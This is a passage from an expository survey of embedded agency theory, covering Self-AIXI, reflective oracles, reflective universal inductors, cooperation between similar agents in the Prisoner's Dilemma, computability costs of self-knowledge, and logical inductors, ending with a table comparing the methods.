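The class also has to contain Self-AIXI's self-model. To predict the next action, the self-model's program needs the probability it gave to the actions so far. It obtains its own text by quining and queries the oracle about that text, without running itself. Self-AIXI also has to compare the values of its actions. Calculating them more and more precisely would never reveal an exact tie, so the agent turns the comparison into an oracle query, as Fallenstein's causal agent does. These steps use only a program and the oracle, so Self-AIXI's policy is in the class.

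We can still write Contrarian, using the oracle to compare the self-model's prediction with 1/2. Contrarian is now in the class, so the self-model has to learn to predict it. Whenever the prediction differs from 1/2, Contrarian always takes the less likely action, and the self-model loses more than one bit. If Contrarian has a prior weight of 1/1000, this can happen only about ten times on average. At all other steps the prediction is exactly 1/2, where the oracle may randomise. Contrarian's behaviour must then approach fair coin flips, which the self-model predicts as well as any predictor could.

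Randomising also explains why this class doesn't contradict John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005, which seemed to rule out any rich solution. One of Nachbar's assumptions is that for every randomising policy in the class, some deterministic policy in the class always takes actions to which the randomising policy gives at least some fixed probability. The oracle's class violates this assumption because it contains a policy that goes through the list of programs, opposing the first at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so at some step it takes an action that this policy would never take.

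Wyeth and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's policy is in the policy class for two kinds of environment. In the first, the agent's predictions of its environment can be calculated to any precision without an oracle. No program can list all environments whose probabilities can be calculated this way, so the agent has to consider a narrower class of environments. In the second, the programs that describe the environment use the same oracle as the agent, which makes it possible to list them.

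This removes one of the two assumptions in Catt and colleagues' theorem. The other, a condition about actions the agent avoids, remains, and Wyeth and colleagues call it "technical and slightly unnatural". Nobody had shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments, so their result does not prove that Self-AIXI converges to optimal planning.

They also correct a formula in the original paper, which weighs the policies without first updating on the action under consideration. They think this was a slip, and note that the uncorrected formula would turn Self-AIXI from an evidential decision theorist into a kind of causal one.

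A shared oracle is easier to accept for one agent than for several. A single agent can use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment, even if the environment doesn't contain an oracle. But Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players share one. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture.

### Treating one's own actions as part of the world

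Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. Its actions change only what it believes about itself, and its observations change only what it believes about the environment. So even if the environment contains a copy of the agent, learning that it tends to cooperate itself doesn't lead the agent to expect the copy to cooperate.

Each agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* has a single set of beliefs about "universes". A universe specifies the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its observations. If the agent gives extra weight to universes in which another player resembles it, its own actions become evidence about that player.

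Some of these agents plan their whole future, as AIXI does, and ignore what their beliefs imply about their own actions. Others use those beliefs as a self-model and plan only k steps ahead. As the self-model learns to predict the results of k-step planning, planning k steps on top of it works roughly like planning 2k steps ahead, then 3k, and so on. Under further assumptions, this too converges to optimal planning.

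These agents have their own grain of truth problem, because the true universe includes the agent and therefore depends on its beliefs. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles and also with a new construction, the reflective universal inductor, which they prove exists. Given a history, the inductor assigns probabilities to what comes next. Its candidate explanations of the history are programs that may themselves query the inductor, so it can make consistent predictions about a universe whose inhabitants use it to predict one another. A reflective oracle answers questions about a program it is given, whereas the inductor starts from what has happened so far.

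### Playing against a similar agent

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues illustrate the effect with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents that have the same beliefs and care only about the current round. Each thinks the other may be an exact copy of itself or may have an independently chosen policy. Let c be the current probability that it is a copy, and p the probability that an independent opponent would cooperate. With the payoffs used so far, the agent expects

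- 2c + 2(1 − c)p from cooperating, and
- 1 + 2(1 − c)p from defecting.

It therefore cooperates if c is above 1/2, whatever p is. Suppose c starts at 0.3. Both agents defect, but because they act alike, each round makes it more likely that they are copies. How quickly c rises depends on how surprising the shared behaviour is. The following figures assume that a policy drawn from the prior would defect in the first round with probability 0.6, and in both of the first two with probability 0.4:

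| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that a random policy would have done this | Probability that the other is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.6) ≈ 0.42 | defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4) ≈ 0.52 | cooperate |

From the third round on, both cooperate. But if the prior gave a weight of 1/2 to policies that always defect, c could never rise above about 0.46, and the agents would defect forever. So whether two identical agents cooperate depends on how much similarity they expected at the start.

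Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues argue that agents should expect a good deal of similarity between themselves and other agents. A universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simplicity gives it more weight. They prove that a universal prior of this kind always links the agent's policy to its environment. The agent's predictions are at least as good with this link as without it, when averaged over universes weighted by the linked prior. This guarantee is modest because the prior being evaluated also sets the weights, and the predictions can be worse in a universe where apparent similarities are misleading.

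Kalai and Lehrer proved that players who learn only about their opponents come close to a Nash equilibrium in repeated games, if they have a grain of truth. The agents that learn about universes instead approach what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two requirements:

- Each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, which may link the other players' actions to its own.
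- Each agent's beliefs correctly predict what actually happens.

Mutual cooperation between twins qualifies. Each twin believes that if it defected, the other would too, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Both cooperate, and nothing contradicts their beliefs. The idea draws on Spohn's earlier "dependency equilibria". If the agents don't believe their choices are linked in this way, the result is the same as in a Nash equilibrium, and twins defect.

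Within each universe the agents consider, the two players choose independently, so neither causes the other to cooperate. Their choices are linked only by each agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. This evidential reasoning agrees with UDT about twins, but it isn't updateless, because the agent discards universes that its observations have ruled out. In the variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent, an agent that can see the million learns nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it takes both boxes. A UDT agent takes only the box with the million, because it still weighs the case where that box is empty.

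### Actions the agent has never taken

An agent that learns by watching itself gets no evidence about what would follow the actions it avoids. If it gives an action probability zero, its prediction of what follows is 0/0, which is undefined, as in the five-and-ten problem. The agents that learn about universes avoid this by giving every possible history a positive probability, which the paper calls a "grain of uncertainty". Including a universe in which everything happens at random among those the agent considers is enough to ensure this.

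This makes the predictions well defined, but they can still be wrong. Suppose we change the earlier example so that "short" pays 7 and ends the round. A Self-AIXI agent considers two policies. Shy always chooses "short", although it would take the 10 if it ever found itself at the second step after "long". Random flips a coin at every choice. The agent reasons as follows:

1. Shy never chooses "long", so if the agent chose "long", it would have to be following Random.
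2. Random takes the 10 only half the time, so "long" is worth 5.
3. "Short" is worth 7, so the agent chooses "short".

At the second step after "long", the agent would take the 10, so its true policy is Shy. The class contains that policy, and after ten rounds of "short" the self-model gives it a weight above 0.999. The agent predicts its own behaviour almost perfectly yet still loses 3 in every round. The example violates the condition about actions the agent avoids. Following the self-model would lose no reward after "short", but after "long" it would earn an expected 5 instead of the available 10.

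The formula that Wyeth and colleagues correct would give a different result here because it doesn't treat choosing "long" as evidence. The agent would try "long" once Shy's weight rose above 0.4. Shy never does this, so the agent's true policy would no longer be in the class.

False beliefs about the environment can persist in the same way. An agent may believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be catastrophic, so it never tries one and never discovers its mistake. Kalai and Lehrer showed that in repeated games where players know their payoffs and see every move, players with such false beliefs still behave much as they would in some Nash equilibrium. They also showed that this fails in more general environments, where an agent may be wrong about the rewards.

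Similar agents may also be unable to learn from experience whether their policies are really linked. Suppose two players always cooperate. One may believe that the other would defect if it did, so that defecting yields 1, or that the other would cooperate regardless, so that defecting yields 3. Both beliefs are consistent with unbroken cooperation, but only the first gives the player a reason to continue. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues settle the question with a second kind of equilibrium, the "embedded equilibrium", in which all players share a probability distribution over the ways their policies might be related. Somebody has to supply that distribution, since the players cannot learn it from a history in which nobody defects.

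The agent that always chooses "short" could correct its mistake if it had its source code. It could run the code on an invented history in which it had already chosen "long" and would find that it then takes the 10.

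## What does each kind of self-knowledge cost?

An agent that runs its own code on an invented history uses computing time. Proof searches and oracles also require calculation, and some questions cannot be answered by any finite calculation. Each method also rests on assumptions that the agent cannot fully check.

### A scale of computability

Computability theorists classify yes-or-no questions by what an ordinary program can do with them:

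- **Computable:** some program always stops with the right answer.
- **Semi-decidable:** some program stops with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, and otherwise runs forever.
- **Limit-computable:** some program keeps revising a guess, and its guesses eventually settle on the right answer, but nothing marks the point at which they have settled.

Whether a statement has a proof of at most a given length is computable, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Without the limit, the question is semi-decidable, because an agent searching for a proof will eventually find one if it exists, but will otherwise search forever. Halting is semi-decidable too, since we can run a program and will eventually see it stop if it does.

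A halting oracle also answers "no" when a program never stops. Its answers are limit-computable, because a procedure can guess that the program never stops, run it, and change the guess if it stops. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the questions a program can answer with a halting oracle are exactly the limit-computable ones. If PA is sound, a provability oracle for PA has the same power, because PA then proves that a program stops exactly when it does.

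Reflective oracles differ in how hard they are to approximate. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* shows that none of them is computable but at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make guesses that converge to the oracle's probabilities. Others are much harder to approximate. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth and colleagues point out that a reflective oracle can give any answers about a machine that never halts. Some reflective oracle therefore has answers about one such machine, run on input x, that encode whether program x halts. Anyone who knew which machine to ask about could use it as a halting oracle.

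### Approximating a reflective oracle

The limit-computable oracle comes from a search through tables of possible answers. First, put all queries in a numbered list. At stage k, a table gives the oracle's probability of returning 1 for each of the first k queries, as a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. The search tests a table as follows:

1. It runs the machines in the first k queries for k steps each, and uses the table whenever one of them calls the oracle.
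2. If a machine runs out of steps or makes a query that is not in the table, it counts as having returned nothing.
3. The table fails if these runs already show that an entry is wrong. For example, a machine may return 1 with a probability above the threshold although its entry is not 1.

If the table passes, the search looks for a table for stage k + 1 that adds the next query and changes the old entries only slightly. If none passes, it returns to an earlier stage and tries a different table there.

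At stage 10, for instance, the entries are multiples of 1/1024, and only 1/2 passes for the liar machine. With ten queries, stage 10 has 1025¹⁰ possible tables, more than 10³⁰.

The search eventually gets past every stage, because a reflective oracle exists and rounding its probabilities gives a table that passes at each one. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely often. The table entries therefore converge to the probabilities of a reflective oracle.

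The user cannot tell how far this method has progressed. Suppose one query asks whether a machine returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and the machine counts to 10^12 before it returns 1. Until about stage 10^12, the test stops the machine before it returns anything, so a table with the entry 0 can pass. If the search tries 0 first, the user sees the wrong answer, 0, throughout those stages.

Could a second program calculate how long to wait? Suppose `waiting_time` told us when the guess for a query would be within 1/3 of its final value. We could then write:

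```
def Impatient():
    me = own_source()
    k = waiting_time(me, 1/2)
    if guess(me, 1/2, k) > 1/2:
        return 0
    return 1
```

Impatient is an ordinary program that always stops, so the oracle's answer about it must be a definite 0 or 1. A guess within 1/3 of that answer is on the correct side of 1/2. But Impatient returns 0 if the guess is above 1/2 and 1 if it is below, so the oracle would be wrong. Therefore `waiting_time` cannot exist.

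*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* uses a similar argument to show that no single method can turn every reflective oracle into a halting oracle. A machine that could decide halting could check whether the guesses at a limit-computable oracle's answer would ever again change by more than a small amount. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about the machine's behaviour and do the opposite.

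### The cost of finite cases

Many agents need answers about only a few programs, and a finite calculation may then be enough, though it can still be enormous. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, there are 100^50 = 10^100 texts of 50 symbols. Checking them all at 10^18 per second would take 10^82 seconds, while the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Each extra symbol multiplies the work by 100.

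Even a better search needs a limit, and no program can calculate a sufficient limit for every statement. Searching up to that limit would decide whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do. When a problem can be translated into provability logic, the search is unnecessary.

For a reflective oracle, the cost depends on the method of Fallenstein and colleagues, which turns a finite set of queries into a game and reads the answers off its equilibrium. For n queries whose machines make at most B oracle calls each, the game has

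n(2B + 1)

players. Matching Pennies needs two queries, one for each player's E. Each E runs the world program twice, and each run calls the oracle once for the opponent's move, so B is 2. The method therefore solves a two-player game by way of a game with 2 × 5 = 10 players. Ten queries with five calls each would need 110.

Finding the equilibrium is hard in general. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 2006 that even finding a close approximation to one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class always have a solution, but nobody knows a method guaranteed to find it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon proved that the problem is just as hard with only two players. Calculating the oracle's answers some other way would not avoid this difficulty, because Fallenstein and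 colleagues also show how to turn a game into oracle queries, so any fast way to answer those queries would also find equilibria quickly.

Choosing among equilibria is harder still. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that it is NP-hard to determine whether a game has an equilibrium that gives the players at least a given payoff. This matters for proposals to pick the reflective oracle with the best outcome.

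### Reflective oracles with a time limit

The forum post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* tries to define a computable oracle that needs to be right only about machines that stop soon enough. Limiting each machine to a running time polynomial in its input n fails, because machines can use the oracle to give themselves more time.

Let S be a program that runs for 10^300 steps. The machine T(n) simulates S for n steps. If S has not stopped by then, T(n) queries the oracle for the output of T(2ⁿ) and returns the answer. Writing down 2ⁿ takes only about n binary digits, so T stays within its time limit. T(10) queries the oracle about T(1024), which queries it about T(2^1024), which can simulate S for more than 10^308 steps, long enough for S to stop. An oracle that was right about all three would therefore reveal what S returns. The same method works for any program that stops, however long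 it takes.

The post's remedy is to set one limit at the start for the whole chain. Every machine that the first one asks about, and every machine that those ask about in turn, must keep its running time and query length within that limit, so only finitely many queries matter. If a machine breaks the limit, the oracle may give any answer about it.

Such an oracle would still be powerful. Many machines could share a long calculation that needs little memory, with each doing a few steps and passing the intermediate state to the next in a query. The oracle could also determine whether a puzzle has a solution. Suppose a puzzle has 100 yes-or-no choices, and a machine makes them at random and returns 1 only if they solve it. The machine returns 1 with probability at least 1/2^100 if a solution exists, and never returns 1 if none does. One query with a threshold of 1/2^101 distinguishes the two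 cases.

The author calls these results "super-preliminary" and spent about two hours on them. A reader found the proof about memory unclear and the existence proof not rigorous, though they expected the existence proof to work. Nobody in the discussion gave an upper limit on the oracle's power. Even if the details work, somebody has to calculate the oracle's answers, which could take far longer than running any of the machines that use them.

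### What each agent has to assume

An agent that acts on proofs relies on the soundness of its formal system, which the system itself cannot prove. If the agent moves from PA to a stronger system such as ZFC, it relies on ZFC instead. Limiting the length of proofs weakens the assumption, because the agent then needs only that no false statement has a proof within the limit.

An agent with a reflective oracle assumes that other agents use the same oracle, because the oracle's answers describe what machines do when they consult it. In the stag hunt, suppose the first hunter's oracle leads both hunters to choose stag, while the second hunter's oracle leads both to choose hare. The first hunter asks about the second and gets the answer, with certainty, that they will choose stag, so the first chooses stag too. But the second hunter consults the other oracle and chooses hare. The first gets nothing,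 although both hunters run the same program and both oracles are reflective. Further queries to the first oracle would not expose the mistake.

So the agents must share one oracle, and their code doesn't determine which of the consistent oracles it is. Wyeth and colleagues use a single oracle even when players have different sets of actions, and it keeps track of which set each query concerns. If each player had a separate oracle, the oracles would have to answer questions about one another consistently.

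### When the source is slightly wrong

The two methods respond differently to small errors. When an agent reads its source code, the size of an error in the text is a poor guide to the size of the error in its conclusion. If someone changes `return 1` to `return 2` in the program Count, every proof about the old text remains valid, but none describes the new program's output. Adding a comment changes more characters but doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

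An error in the axioms can be worse. If a new axiom contradicts the others, the system proves every statement, including "A() is not 1". An agent with the chicken rule then takes whichever action it checks first, regardless of the payoffs. The agent given earlier for Newcomb's problem checks one-boxing first, so it would get the million by luck.

Errors in a reflective oracle's thresholds are milder, at least for a single agent. Suppose the oracle is reliable only if a machine's probability differs from the threshold by more than δ. The agent that Fallenstein and colleagues designed asks whether E returns 1 with probability above 1/2, and that probability is

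1/2 + (V(1) − V(0)) / 2.

The oracle can mislead the agent only if the two expected utilities differ by at most 2δ, so the agent never loses more than 2δ. Suppose δ is 0.01 and $20 has utility 1. In the choice between $20 and $15, E's probability is 0.375, which is far enough from 1/2 that the oracle answers correctly. In the choice between $20 and $19.99, the oracle may answer incorrectly, in which case the agent loses a cent.

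In a game, each player would still choose an action within 2δ of the best, but a small error can change which equilibrium they play. The stag hunt has an equilibrium in which each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.75. If one hunter's probability rises to 0.76, the other should always choose stag, and if it falls to 0.74, the other should always choose hare. The equilibrium in which both always choose stag tolerates larger errors, since stag remains the best choice as long as the other hunter chooses it more than 75% of the time.

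In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a related problem for players whose payoffs include a small random amount drawn from a continuous range. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected value, and the random amounts almost always prevent this. The players then fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their result allows only payoffs that programs can describe, which rules out adding arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also treat machines that never halt in whatever way makes the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within their model, but the model excludes the random payoffs that Foster and Young considered.

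None of this helps a user who stops the search for a limit-computable oracle too early. The answer about the machine that counts to 10^12 is then 0 when it should be 1, and the 2δ bound does not apply to an error that large.

### Logical induction

A logical inductor avoids both the unlimited proof search and the impossible device. It is an ordinary program that sets market prices each day, which are its probabilities. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program gradually publishes theorems. The traders are all the programs that can compute each day's orders in polynomial time, and their orders must vary continuously with the prices.

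Garrabrant and colleagues require that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm does the following on day n:

1. It takes the first n traders on a list of all of them and scales down any trade that could exceed the trader's budget.
2. It combines their orders into those of a single trading firm, in which traders further down the list have less weight.
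3. It searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars that day, however the open questions turn out.

Because the orders are continuous, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, and a brute-force search finds them. The firm's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which adds up to one dollar. If any trader on the list could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, so no trader on the list can.

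The inductor can learn what a program will do before it has time to run the program. Suppose an agent's program stops and returns 1 every day. The inductor's probability on day n for "the agent returns 1 on day n" then approaches 1, even if running the program takes far longer than the inductor has. This only requires that the statements be quick to write down. If instead 30% of the outputs are 1, and the outputs follow no pattern that the traders can detect, the probability approaches 0.3.

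The inductor also learns its own probabilities. If it gives each statement in a series a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it becomes nearly certain that it does so, except when the probability is very close to either limit. The exception matters for paradoxical statements such as "on day n, the inductor gives this statement a probability below 0.8". If the price were clearly below 0.8, the statement would be true and traders would buy it. If the price were clearly above 0.8, the statement would be false and they would sell. The price therefore converges to 0.8, so closely that no trader can predict which side it will fall on. A reflective oracle handles the liar machine by randomising, whereas the inductor's prices are deterministic but unpredictable to anyone with as little computing time as the traders.

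The inductor also learns to trust its later judgements. Given that it will later assign a statement a probability above 0.95, its current probability for that statement is at least about 0.95. Paradoxical statements are again an exception, because it can predict that it will misjudge some of them.

A logical inductor gains some of the confidence in its axioms that an agent using proofs has to assume. If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, an inductor based on PA comes to believe by day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from PA. But the probability it assigns to PA having no contradiction of any length stays below 1 forever.

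These guarantees hold only in the long run. We could replace the prices on the first million days with nonsense, and the result would still be a logical inductor. This makes it robust to temporary errors, but the theorems guarantee nothing about any particular day. No program can calculate, for every provable statement and every level below 1, a day after which the statement's price stays above that level. Such a program would let us decide what is provable, because the price of an unprovable statement always settles below 1. Each day's prices are computable, but their final values are only limit-computable. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical".

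### Why a logical inductor still needs exploration

An agent with a logical inductor can compare actions using conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two prices. These ratios can be badly wrong when the prices are small. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a statement has a price of 0.01, while its conjunction with another statement has a price of 0.12. The ratio is 12, so they cap conditional probabilities at 1.

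More time corrects such errors only if a trader can profit from correcting them. Suppose, as in Garrabrant's version of the five-and-ten problem, that the agent always takes the 5 because its inductor undervalues the 10. The inductor gives only a 10% chance of getting 10 if the agent takes the 10. A trader who knows better could buy one share in "the agent takes the 10 and gets 10" and cover the full price by selling a tenth of a share in "the agent takes the 10". If the agent took the 10, the trader would receive $1 and owe $0.10. But because the agent always takes the 5, both shares are worthless and the trader earns nothing by correcting the price.

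If the agent takes the 10 at random in 1% of rounds, it does so about 10 times in 1,000 rounds, and the trader earns about 10 × $0.90 = $9. If the error persisted, the trader's profits would grow without limit, which the inductor's prices rule out. Exploration therefore has to go on forever, with the costs described earlier.

### The costs side by side

| Method | Place on the scale | Cost in finite cases | What the agent assumes | Effect of a small error |
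|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search with a length limit | Computable | 10^100 texts for a blind search at 50 symbols | No false statement has a proof within the limit | One changed character or axiom can reverse the conclusion |
| Proof search without a limit | Semi-decidable | May never stop | The formal system is sound | The same |
| Halting oracle, used to ask about proofs | Limit-computable | No general method | The formal system is sound and the oracle is correct | The same |
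| Reflective oracle | Never computable, sometimes limit-computable | An equilibrium of a game with n(2B + 1) players | All the machines share one oracle | A threshold error of δ costs one agent at most 2δ, but can change the equilibrium in a game |
| Reflective oracle with a time limit | Computable, if the existence proof can be completed | Unknown | All the machines share one oracle and one limit | Not studied |
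| Logical inductor | Computable each day, limit-computable in the long run | No computable limit on the time it takes to learn | The axioms are consistent, and the agent explores | Any finite number of days with wrong prices leaves the long-run guarantees intact |
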